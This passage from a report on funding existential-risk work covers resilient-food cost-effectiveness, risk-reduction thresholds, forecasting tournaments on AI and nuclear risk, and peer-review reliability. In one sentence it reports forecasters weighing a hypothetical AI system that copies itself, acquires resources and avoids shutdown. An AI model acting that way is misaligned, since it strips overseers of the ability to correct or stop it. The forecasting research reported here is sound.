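The AI inputs are also out of date. The paper put spending on AI safety at about $10 million a year, whereas Coefficient Giving's AI staff expected to direct about $1 billion in 2026. An extra dollar for AI safety is worth less when the field is better funded. But the paper also accepts that advanced AI would cut short the usefulness of resilient foods, either by destroying humanity or by providing much better technology. If such AI arrived in five years, preparation that should have lasted 20 years would lose three-quarters of its value, and preparation meant to last 75 years would lose over 90%. New inputs could therefore move the result in either direction.

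The 98% and 99% figures cover only uncertainty about the inputs. Denkenberger and colleagues warn that the difficulty of predicting humanity's long-term future "significantly reduces our overall confidence". On its website, ALLFED leaves out this warning and concludes from the paper that resilient foods "should be a top priority". In a companion paper on disasters that disable electricity and industry, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, the same researchers were only 50–88% confident that spending about $40 million on preparation would do more good than AI safety.

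### The reviews

The Unjournal chose the resilient-foods paper for its first published evaluation. In *Unjournal's 1st eval is up*, Reinstein (2023) introduces the reviewers as Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst; Anca Hanea, who studies how to combine expert judgements; and Scott Janzwood, a political scientist. The Unjournal published their reviews with the authors' reply. The ratings are out of 100, with 90% credible intervals where the reviewer gave them.

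| Rating | Bates | Hanea | Janzwood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall assessment | 40 (20–60) | 80 (60–90) | 65 |
| Methods | 50 (40–60) | 70 (50–90) | Not qualified to judge |
| Advancing knowledge and practice | 30 (20–60) | 80 (70–90) | 70 |
| Relevance to global priorities | 90 (60–95) | 85 (70–90) | 80 |

All three thought the paper highly relevant, but they disagreed about how good it was. Of the three, Bates rated it highest for relevance and lowest overall. He doubted he would ever read a paper with more potential importance to global priorities, but thought it premature to move money from AI safety to food because of it.

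Bates objected most to the choice of comparison. Because the paper compares food research with AI safety rather than with doing nothing, a poor case for AI safety can make a mediocre case for food look excellent. Food research could even do harm and still rank higher if AI safety did more harm. The authors replied that they chose AI safety because many people consider AI the greatest existential risk. They wanted to attract new money to food research, not take it from AI safety.

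Comparing food with doing nothing would also raise the question of counterfactual impact. Anyone who could make cheap food without much sunlight would earn a fortune if harvests failed and prices soared, so Bates asked why companies would not develop it anyway. The paper's answer is that existing producers do not plan for global catastrophes. That may be true of a nuclear winter, but it is less convincing for a 10% shortfall, which is likely within a few decades according to the survey version.

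He also doubted the assumption of logarithmic returns. If the $86 million buys an invention, the first dollars achieve nothing until the invention works, and the figure of 400 has no basis. The authors answered that some early steps are cheap and useful on their own, such as finding out which foods could feed the most people. This is a fair reply for the first million dollars or so, but nobody has tested how quickly returns fall after that.

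Bates called it "prima facie absurd" that $86 million could prevent so much of the damage from a nuclear war. The estimate seemed to assume that transport and distribution would survive the war, and it left out the cost of producing the food afterwards. The authors agreed that their estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it, but they gave no new figure. If the preparation cost ten times as much, the average dollar spent on resilient foods would do only about twice as much good as a dollar spent on AI safety in the survey version, and about the same amount in Sandberg's.

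Hanea liked the paper but noted that the authors had varied the model's inputs but never its structure. Janzwood, who disclosed that Sandberg was a friend and had served on his doctoral committee, worried that officials might think a figure like 84% came from past events or experiments, so he suggested adding a phrase such as "high confidence". A phrase would be easier to read, but it would also hide that half of the survey replies came from people with ties to ALLFED.

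### Basis points per dollar

Knowing how cost-effective resilient foods are relative to AI safety is of little use to a funder who doubts the value of both. Other researchers therefore estimate how many basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of risk a project removes per dollar.

If 8 billion people are alive, lowering the probability of extinction by one basis point saves 8 billion × 0.0001 = 800,000 lives on average. The charity adviser SoGive treats £5,000 per life saved as its gold standard for charities that help people now. At that rate, the reduction is worth £4 billion, even if people not yet born count for nothing.

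That is what the reduction is worth, which may be far more than a funder should pay. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2026) explains the difference with headphones. Good headphones are worth at least $6,000 to him, but he has no reason to pay that much when he can buy excellent ones for under $500. A funder with a limited budget should likewise look for the cheapest reductions in risk.

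Sempere reviewed ten ways to judge whether a project is cheap enough. He ruled out randomised trials because nobody can run several copies of the world and count the catastrophes. He also rejected scoring rubrics because a project with twice the score is not necessarily twice as good. He was more open to estimating risk reduction directly and to asking people how much they value one project relative to another, although both take a lot of effort. The only two methods he fully recommended were estimating intermediate results, such as useful research findings, and checking projects against rough thresholds.

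He calculated three thresholds himself:

- **Fund enthusiastically** if a basis point costs less than about $5.4 million. He divided the money available for reducing existential risk ($3–15 billion) by the total risk (7–30%). At this price, the existing money could in principle remove all of the risk.
- **Fund** if a basis point costs less than it does through technical AI safety research, for which his median estimate is about $27 million. He assumed that the AI safety community had so far reduced existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%.
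- **Do not fund** if a basis point costs more than about $3 billion. He imagined a project that employs 10–100 million people for 5–50 years and takes the risk from 100% to zero. A project with a higher cost per basis point could not solve the problem even with an effort on that scale.

The second threshold is the most useful in principle but the least reliable. Its median is $27 million, but its mean is about $94 billion because in a few simulated cases the AI safety community achieves almost nothing for its money. SoGive, which commissioned the work, thought the community might have reduced risk by more than 2%, which would lower the threshold.

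In 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities published another threshold, finding that a project must reduce existential risk by about 1.5 basis points per billion dollars to do ten times as much good as the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bed nets. The estimate counts only people who live during the next 120 to 180 years and assumes that their numbers and quality of life stay close to today's. It also assumes that a funder cares only about the average result and that each extra dollar does as much good as the last. Among people alive now, a reduction of 1.5 basis points would save 1.2 million lives in expectation, at about $830 per life.

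The figure does not show that any real project achieves 1.5 basis points per billion dollars. It also depends heavily on the funder's attitude to risk. Some of the projects that Rethink Priorities modelled had a 45% chance of increasing existential risk if they had any effect. They looked good on average, but a funder even slightly averse to making things worse would rate them below doing nothing.

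Sempere also lists several earlier figures. Zhang, of the Long-Term Future Fund, once suggested paying $100 million to $1 billion per basis point, based on a gut feeling about the available grants. Open Philanthropy used a figure equivalent to $20 billion per basis point, apparently as the threshold for doing better than global health charities.

| Figure | Cost of one basis point | Basis points per $1 billion |
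| --- | --- | --- |
| Resilient foods, the authors' median for $100 million | $0.5 million | 2,000 |
| Sempere: fund enthusiastically | $5.4 million | 185 |
| Sempere: technical AI safety research | $27 million | 37 |
| Zhang | $100 million to $1 billion | 1 to 10 |
| Rethink Priorities: ten times as good as bed nets | $670 million | 1.5 |
| Sempere: do not fund | $3 billion | 0.3 |
| Open Philanthropy | $20 billion | 0.05 |

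The first row comes from the reply to Bates, which gives a median of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of humanity's potential per dollar. The reply converts this to 500 basis points per billion dollars, but the correct figure is 2,000. The estimate also measures something slightly different from extinction risk, because a nuclear war could reduce humanity's potential without causing extinction.

Even so, ALLFED's estimate puts resilient foods about 11 times above Sempere's most ambitious threshold. Either ALLFED has found one of the best opportunities in the world, or its estimate is much too high.

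### Why the highest estimate is probably too high

The estimate may be too high because of what decision analysts call the optimiser's curse. Suppose ten projects each do 1 unit of good per dollar, and a funder's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 3 units. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 5.6. A funder who picks the project with the highest estimate will therefore usually pick one with a large error in its favour, even if the funder makes every estimate honestly.

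The usual correction combines the estimate with a prior, which is what the funder would have expected before seeing it, for instance from similar projects. If both follow a bell curve, each gets a weight of one divided by the square of its standard deviation. Suppose similar projects are worth 1 unit with a standard deviation of 1, and the new estimate is 10 with a standard deviation of 3:

adjusted value = (1 × 1 + 10 × 1/9) ÷ (1 + 1/9) = 1.9

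The estimate gets only a tenth of the total weight, so a project that looked ten times better than usual is probably less than twice as good. A second project, with an estimate of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, has an adjusted value of 2.5, so the funder should prefer it even though its original estimate was less than half as high.

The same correction works on a logarithmic scale for estimates that could be wrong by factors of ten or more. Suppose a funder initially thinks that food and AI safety are equally good, give or take a factor of 10, and that the ratios in the food paper could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. The paper's ratios then get a fifth of the weight, so the ratio for the next dollar falls from 400 to about 3, and the ratio for the average dollar falls from 20 to about 2. Food still looks better, but by too little to justify 98% confidence.

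The adjusted values depend on the prior, and a funder can choose a bad one. A bell curve centred on 1 gives almost no probability to a project being ten times better than usual. A funder who practises hits-based giving should use a prior that gives more probability to extreme successes, so that high estimates are corrected less. But the correction should still be large for an estimate based on eight survey replies.

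### Thorstad's objections to the arithmetic

Even a correct estimate of risk reduction does not show how much good the reduction does. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that common calculations exaggerate that value by many orders of magnitude.

One of his examples comes from Bostrom, who imagined that humanity could survive on Earth for another billion years, with 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average. Thorstad replies that this reduction sounds tiny only because it refers to the total risk over a billion years, or ten million centuries. To have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving that long, humanity would need to keep the risk below about two in a million in every century. Many people who worry about existential risk put it at 15–20% for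 this century alone, so the change Bostrom describes would be enormous.

Thorstad's second objection is that saving humanity from one danger leaves it exposed to the others. If the total risk is 20% in every century, humanity can expect to survive about four more centuries. A project that prevents one catastrophe therefore gains about four centuries on average, rather than the thousands used in many calculations.

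Thorstad applied this to a well-known model of a $250 billion biosecurity programme. In the model's most favourable version, the programme bought a year of life for between 13 cents and $5. The cost rose to between $50 and $200 with a total risk of 20% per century, and to between $250 and $1,000 if the programme reduced risk only in the present century. He puts the cost for the best global health charities at about $100, so he thinks they may do more good. His argument also implies, contrary to a common intuition, that removing any one danger helps less when the world is more dangerous.

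His third objection concerns population. Birth rates fall as countries become richer, so future generations may be much smaller than these calculations assume.

The most common answer is that the danger may be temporary, a possibility Thorstad mostly sets aside in his paper. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) supposes a 10% chance that humanity could ever reduce existential risk to almost zero, and a 10% chance that it would survive long enough to do so. Preventing a catastrophe is then a hundred times less valuable than if a safe future were certain. Since some estimates of the number of future people run to 10⁵² or more, dividing by a hundred barely matters.

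This reply shows that Thorstad's conclusion depends on risk staying high, but it makes the case for reducing risk depend on a small chance of a vast future. As one commenter pointed out, many funders do not accept that assumption, and hardly any serious cost-effectiveness model includes it. The blogger also suggests that the expected value may be infinite. Another commenter objected that every alternative would then also have infinite expected value, making it impossible to choose between them.

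Thorstad's objections matter much less when a funder compares resilient foods with AI safety than when it compares either of them with bed nets. Both parts of that model measure benefits as a share of the same future, so a shorter or smaller future makes both less valuable and leaves the ratio about the same. The Rethink Priorities threshold mostly avoids these objections because it excludes everyone who lives more than 180 years from now.

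### The judgement that remains without a number

Sempere argues that funders who rely on expert intuition, rather than on estimates with errors this large, still have an "implicit bar for funding". Suppose a funder would never knowingly pay more than $100 million per basis point of risk reduction. If it gives a project $1 million, it is implicitly judging that the project will reduce risk by at least a hundredth of a basis point, even if no one writes that judgement down.

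A written estimate does not always lead to a better decision. People may accept a figure like 98% when they would have questioned an expert's hunch, and the expert may know things that no model includes. But writing an estimate down lets other people find its mistakes, which they can't do in the same way with a grantmaker's private impression. Bates could challenge the $86 million cost because the authors had published their assumptions, and the authors then agreed that it was probably too low.

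A model can also show which missing fact would most affect a decision. Denkenberger and colleagues call for pilot projects to find out what resilient foods would cost. They put the typical cost of a pilot plant for a new industrial process at $1–20 million. If the main question is whether the full preparation would cost $80 million or ten times as much, a funder could pay for one or two pilot plants before deciding whether to fund the rest.

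## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: how far experts disagree about the risks

Estimating how much risk a grant removes requires an estimate of the risk itself. The comparison of resilient foods with AI safety, for example, assumed that AI threatened about 5% of humanity's potential. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger points out that policy debates usually assume a risk is large enough to matter, but hardly anyone says how large they think it is. He is research director of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more accurate.

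Analysts can estimate common dangers by counting past cases, but this works badly for nuclear war and not at all for advanced AI, so estimates of those risks depend on judgement. By 2022, nuclear weapons had existed for 77 years. If Hiroshima and Nagasaki count as one use, the rate is 1.3% a year. If the Second World War was too exceptional to count, the rate is zero, and a statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of years without an event) shows only that the true rate is probably below about 4% a year. Neither calculation measures how many people a nuclear war would kill.

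### How the tournament worked

FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 experts in various fields and 89 superforecasters. The superforecasters had been unusually accurate in earlier contests, mostly on questions about the next two years. Analysts classified the experts by their publications and work history. The experts were volunteers, so FRI did not claim that they represented their fields. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

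*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's main stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online teams consisting only of experts or only of superforecasters, argued, and revised their forecasts. Finally, FRI merged expert teams with superforecaster teams, and the participants argued and revised again. The tournament had 59 questions, many covering several dates.

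FRI could pay people for accurate short-term forecasts, but not for being right about extinction. For dates after 2030 it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants give their own forecasts and are scored on how well they predict those of the other experts and superforecasters. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends this method for topics that "resist objective scoring". FRI also gave prizes for well-argued explanations, so participants had a financial reason to try to persuade one another.

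### The estimates

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The table gives the median probabilities by 2100. These come from Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), and from two of the institute's own summaries, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* and *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

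| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The expert figures for AI come from about 30 AI specialists, and those for nuclear weapons come from 13 nuclear specialists. FRI asked about engineered pathogens only in a survey after the tournament, because its funders feared that discussing them would spread dangerous information. Superforecasters put the chance of engineered pathogens causing a catastrophe at 0.8% and extinction at 0.01%.

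Which risk ranks first depends on the kind of disaster a funder wants to prevent. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons were to cause extinction. Many forecasters expected some people in remote places to survive even a large nuclear war.

The experts' median estimate for extinction from AI was also about five times their median for nuclear weapons. The two groups differed by a factor of seven or eight on the size of each risk, but they nearly agreed on how much larger the risk from AI was. A funder dividing a fixed budget between these two extinction risks could largely ignore the disagreement, but it matters much more to a funder comparing either of them with bed nets.

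The smallest estimates are the least trustworthy. When FRI asked members of the public for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, their estimates were about six orders of magnitude lower. An FRI employee thought the wording probably affected the tournament's participants less, because they were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the risks, but FRI had not tested this.

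### Why months of argument changed so little

Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, and some blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the effort to persuade people was spread too thinly over the 59 questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about the results, quotes his complaint that he met no one with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant often waited more than a week for feedback and knew most teammates only as anonymous usernames.

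If the format was the main problem, a longer discussion of a single risk should have narrowed the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 and describes it in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. It chose 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

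Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, and they agreed about more than readers might expect from these figures. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of some severe harm from AI, such as a collapse in population or wellbeing, and the concerned group gave a 40% chance. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics not until 2450.

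These dates reflect different starting points. Sceptics observed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group pointed to the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived, and expected something similar when AI became much more intelligent than people.

Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would narrow the disagreement between the two sides. One of the best candidates was a finding by independent testers that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of the risk from about 0.1% to 1%. On average, learning whether one of the best candidate events had happened would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides' estimates.

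Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest another explanation for the disagreement, which is that people may look for evidence that confirms their views when nobody will be able to check their forecasts for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were. The difference between their short-term and long-term forecasts is weak evidence for this explanation, because someone who sincerely expects the danger to come from much more powerful systems would forecast in the same way. Their overestimates of other people's worry are harder to explain as a difference of opinion about AI.

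### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute had outcomes for 38 of the tournament's 172 forecasting questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

| AI progress | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
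| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. A kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, for example, cost $7.50 in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The experts expected faster progress in both fields, so they were more accurate than the superforecasters about AI and less accurate about hydrogen.

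Overall, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than simply assuming that nothing would change. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a good reason to use group medians.

Some later forecasters came closer on AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts with results on five tests. The forecasts were about right on two, fairly close on two more, and 20 percentage points too low on a test of cybersecurity skills.

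FRI found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on any of the long-term risks. Funders therefore can't settle the disagreement about 2100 by following the best short-term forecasters.

One reason is that the two groups disagree about more than the speed of AI progress. After the tournament, FRI asked some of the participants to forecast again, assuming that AI could fully replace human labour by 2070. The median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who replied, and from 2% to 6% among the experts. Someone who now expects faster progress should therefore raise both groups' figures, but they would still differ by a factor of six.

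Waiting will not show which group is right either. Suppose a funder thinks the superforecasters' estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 (2.13%) and the experts' estimate (12%) are equally likely to be right. If the century ends without such a catastrophe, the funder should become only 53% confident in the superforecasters' figure. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence for the experts' figure, but it would come too late to help choose grants.

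### Forecasts since 2022

The tournament ended before the release of ChatGPT, so its figures reflect what participants believed in 2022. FRI now regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and others through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

Experts and superforecasters on this panel largely agree about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in April and May 2026, both groups saw an 80% chance that most panel members would accept before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it by 2047 and the median expert by 2050. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists.

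A few weeks later, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked about AI catastrophes, again meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* puts the experts' median probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10% if it progresses rapidly. In the rapid case, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Both figures are below the 12% from 2022, although AI has advanced faster than either group expected. FRI asked different people this time, so the lower figures do not show that experts have become less worried.

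AI systems now make forecasts too. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that one won the Metaculus Cup, a leading forecasting contest, in September 2026. Those questions had answers within months, but no one can yet check an AI's forecast about 2100. A funder also needs a conditional forecast, such as how far the risk would fall if a certain project got a grant. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains that about a year earlier FRI found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, and that specialists still thought them behind the best superforecasters.

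### How the choice of respondents affects the answer

In February 2026, organisers surveyed people attending a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety. Among the 59 who agreed to publish their answers, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

This is about four times the tournament experts' 6% estimate for extinction from any cause, but the questions differ. Humanity could survive and still permanently lose control of its future. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

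The larger problem is that people who think a danger is serious are more likely to work on it and to be invited to a summit about it. Suppose there are 1,000 AI researchers, of whom 800 put the risk at 1% and 200 put it at 25%. If 5% of the first group and half of the second go into AI safety, that field will contain 40 people who say 1% and 100 who say 25%. Even if everyone in AI safety answered a survey honestly, the median would be 25%, while the median for all 1,000 researchers is 1%.

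A critic of the summit survey objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared views and had recommended memos promoting certain priorities before some of them answered. An organiser replied that many guests had long thought about these questions, and that many had probably answered before reading the memos. The reply is a fair defence against the charge that the memos caused the results, but it does not address the effect of the guest list.

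The tournament had a milder version of the same problem. About 42% of its experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism community, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. For the 2023 follow-up, FRI sought concerned people through that community and the staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. That group's 25% therefore represents the view of concerned experts, not experts in general.

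Superforecasters are a selected group as well. They earned their reputations largely on short-term questions, where expecting little change often works well. The same habit could lead them to underestimate the probability of an event that has never happened.

Selection does not show which group is wrong, since some people may work on AI safety because they studied the arguments closely and were convinced. A better survey would draw names at random from a list fixed in advance, such as everyone who published at the main AI conferences, and report how many replied. It would also ask what respondents believed before they entered the field, to help show whether studying the danger made them more worried or they chose to study it because they were already worried.

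### Choosing grants when the probabilities are in dispute

A project that would cut the risk of extinction from AI by 1% of its current level has a very different value depending on which of the two 2022 medians is used.

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Risk removed | 0.38 basis points | 3 basis points |
| Lives saved on average, out of 8 billion | 304,000 | 2.4 million |
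| Cost per basis point if the project costs $100 million | $263 million | $33 million |

The project is worth almost eight times as much on the experts' figures, but this may not affect the decision. A funder using Rethink Priorities' threshold of about $670 million per basis point would approve the $100 million project on either estimate. The two estimates would lead to different decisions only if the project cost between roughly $250 million and $2 billion. It makes sense to work out this range before deciding which group is right.

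The example also assumes both groups expect the project to remove the same share of the risk. Someone who thinks the risk is low because governments would respond in time might also expect a private research project to add little.

If the choice of estimate does matter, a funder could average the two. The ordinary average of 0.38% and 3% is 1.69%, which would make the project worth 1.69 basis points. This is the right method for a funder who thinks one group is correct and considers each equally likely to be right. A funder who thinks both are wrong by some unknown factor might prefer the geometric mean (the square root of the product of the two figures), which is about 1.07%.

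The ordinary average is very sensitive to high estimates. If a funder gives a 10% weight to someone who puts the risk at 25%, the average rises from 1.69% to about 4%, while the geometric mean rises only to about 1.5%. A funder who uses the ordinary average should therefore check carefully how the most worried respondents were chosen.

There is some evidence for siding with the superforecasters, because people with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of the risk. The fifth of AI experts with the highest scores gave a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction from AI, compared with 3% for all AI experts. But that fifth was only five people, and superforecasters did better at reciprocal scoring because they were good at predicting one another. They are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together. The AI benchmark results favour the experts, but for the reasons above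 they are weak evidence about extinction. Neither group's record is strong enough to justify ignoring the other.

A third option is to give each view part of the budget, much as the S-process does with recommenders. Splitting works better when returns diminish, because each side can then fund its best few projects before any weaker ones. Disagreement alone is not a good reason to split, because if one project is the best use of every dollar on the funder's average estimate, giving half the money to something else loses value.

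The two sides may also want to fund similar work. When FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks, both superforecasters and experts gave the largest share to AI. The summit's guests, despite their much higher estimates, leaned slightly towards spending less on the risk of AI takeover and clearly towards spending more on the risk of people using AI to seize power. Their answers depended both on where more money was needed and on how large they thought each risk was.

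A funder could therefore ask two groups with different estimates of the risks to rank the same proposals, first fund the proposals that both groups support, and then divide the rest of the budget between the groups. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. The funder could decide now which results would change each group's share, before anyone knows which group the results will favour.

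## Repeated reviews of the same work: do panels agree, and do they predict results?

People who disagree about the size of a risk might still agree about which research deserves attention. Researchers can test this by giving several reviewers the same papers or proposals and comparing their ratings. A harder test is whether the work the reviewers rated highly produced better results.

### Is this paper about existential risk?

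The simplest judgement is whether a paper concerns existential or global catastrophic risk at all. In 2017, researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for phrases such as "human extinction" and "end of the world". Volunteers sorted the results for a public bibliography called TERRA, The Existential Risk Research Assessment. *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning* (Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues, 2020) describes the method and its first results.

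Volunteers read titles and abstracts in random order and had to label a paper relevant only if it was explicitly about the possibility, probability, impact or management of such a risk. A paper on the chance that an asteroid kills everyone would count, but one on the geological traces of a past impact would not.

By August 2018, 51 volunteers had labelled 10,001 papers, 5,961 of which had labels from at least two people. Of those 5,961, 1,722 received at least one vote for relevance, but only 628 received a second. The volunteers agreed 87% of the time overall, mainly because they unanimously rejected 71% of the papers. Among papers that anyone had called relevant, agreement was 56%. It was highest for biotechnology, at 74%.

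Some of this disagreement arose because volunteers were told to include a paper when in doubt. CSER later reported that volunteers could be too permissive, especially at first, and it removed some papers by hand.

The team used the labels to train a neural network, which read the first 200 words of each abstract and estimated the probability that the paper was relevant. They trained it on 80% of the labelled papers that had abstracts and tested it on the rest. They then chose three cut-offs and applied them to 2,758 unlabelled papers.

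| Cut-off | Relevant papers missed | Papers left for people to read | Share of those likely to be relevant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 4% | 1,258 | 24% |
| Medium | 25% | 696 | 33% |
| High | 50% | 243 | 50% |

The low cut-off saves more than half of the reading and misses few relevant publications. But these figures depend on the volunteers' labels being correct, and the volunteers often disagreed. They also exclude anything the original search missed, including many books.

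TERRA identifies a paper's subject, not its relevance to decisions. A study of how long face masks keep working could matter a great deal in an extreme pandemic, but TERRA would exclude it if it never discussed a global catastrophe. The bibliography is therefore more useful for starting a literature review than for deciding what to fund.

It is hard to tell how current TERRA is. CSER says on the project's home page, *The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA)*, that monthly updates continue, but the list in its *TERRA updates 2019-2021* ends in January 2021. CSER thinks newer language models might sort papers better, but that it is too early to use them for this. The Unjournal already uses such models to suggest papers for review.

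### What zero agreement means

Grant reviewers judge a project's quality as well as its topic. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research, usually asks about three scientists to score each proposal from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated this process with 43 reviewers and 25 real proposals and found no agreement among the reviewers about which proposals were better.

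Their statistic measures how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between proposals. Suppose three reviewers give one proposal 2, 3 and 4, and three others give a second proposal 4, 2 and 3. Both average 3, so all the variation comes from the reviewers and the statistic is 0. If the scores were 2, 2 and 3 for one proposal and 5, 6 and 6 for the other, the statistic would be about 0.94. Pier and colleagues estimated it at 0, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14. Two scores for the same proposal were no more alike than scores for different proposals, as The Incidental Economist's *Why the Medical Research Grant System Could Be Costing Us Great Ideas* explains.

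However, all 25 proposals had eventually won funding, some after revision. As with the papers The Unjournal selects for review, agreement looks weaker when proposals are of similar quality. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, measured this effect in 2,076 NIH applications across the full range of quality. The agreement statistic was 0.34 for a single score and 0.61 for the average of three. When they kept only the better-scored two-thirds of the applications, it fell to zero.

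That probably explains some, but not all, of Pier and colleagues' result. Erosheva and colleagues measured agreement between the same scores they had used to select the best applications. This removes more variation than selecting applications by other reviewers' scores. Suppose NIH funds the 18% of proposals that three reviewers rate best, and new reviewers then score them. If quality and errors follow bell curves, agreement between single scores should fall from 0.34 to about 0.2, which is still above Pier and colleagues' interval.

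A larger experiment also found low agreement. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) analysed the scores that 412 scientists gave to 48 proposals, half of which were early versions that NIH had turned down. The average of three scores had a reliability of only 0.2, which corresponds to about 0.08 for one score.

Reviewers agreed most about the investigator (the scientist who would lead the work) and least about the project's significance, the NIH criterion closest to relevance. Reaching a reliability of 0.5 on significance would take 17 to 21 reviewers. Reviewers for The Unjournal also agreed less about relevance than about methods. Fund managers who rely on an applicant's record may therefore agree more often, but they could all be making the same mistake, such as counting publications instead of judging the idea.

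Reviewers agree more often about weak proposals than strong ones. In another set of medical applications, pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best, according to *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*. The gap exists partly because a much wider range of scores counted as too poor to fund.

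Discussion makes a panel look more reliable than it is. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) found that in mock NIH panels, agreement rose from 0.08 among individual reviewers before discussion to 0.67 among members of the same panel afterwards. Agreement between panels was −0.05. The members had persuaded one another, but a different panel would have made different choices. Agreement that S-process recommenders reach during a meeting is similarly weak evidence that they are right.

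The largest recent study comes from Norway. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 89,284 reviews from four funders and found a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29 for a single review. Most of the disagreement depended on the proposal or on how a particular reviewer reacted to it, and little came from reviewers who were consistently harsh or lenient. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than others, perhaps because they noticed more points that experts dispute. Funders of research on catastrophic risk should not assume that finding better specialists will produce a consensus.

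By contrast, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement among reviewers of proposals to a European Union research programme. The findings may conflict less than they appear to, because reviewers can give similar scores without distinguishing good proposals from bad ones. Of the four funders, Foundation Dam, one of the Norwegian ones, had the closest agreement between reviewers' scores but the lowest reliability, because most of its proposals received similar marks.

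### Do better scores predict better results?

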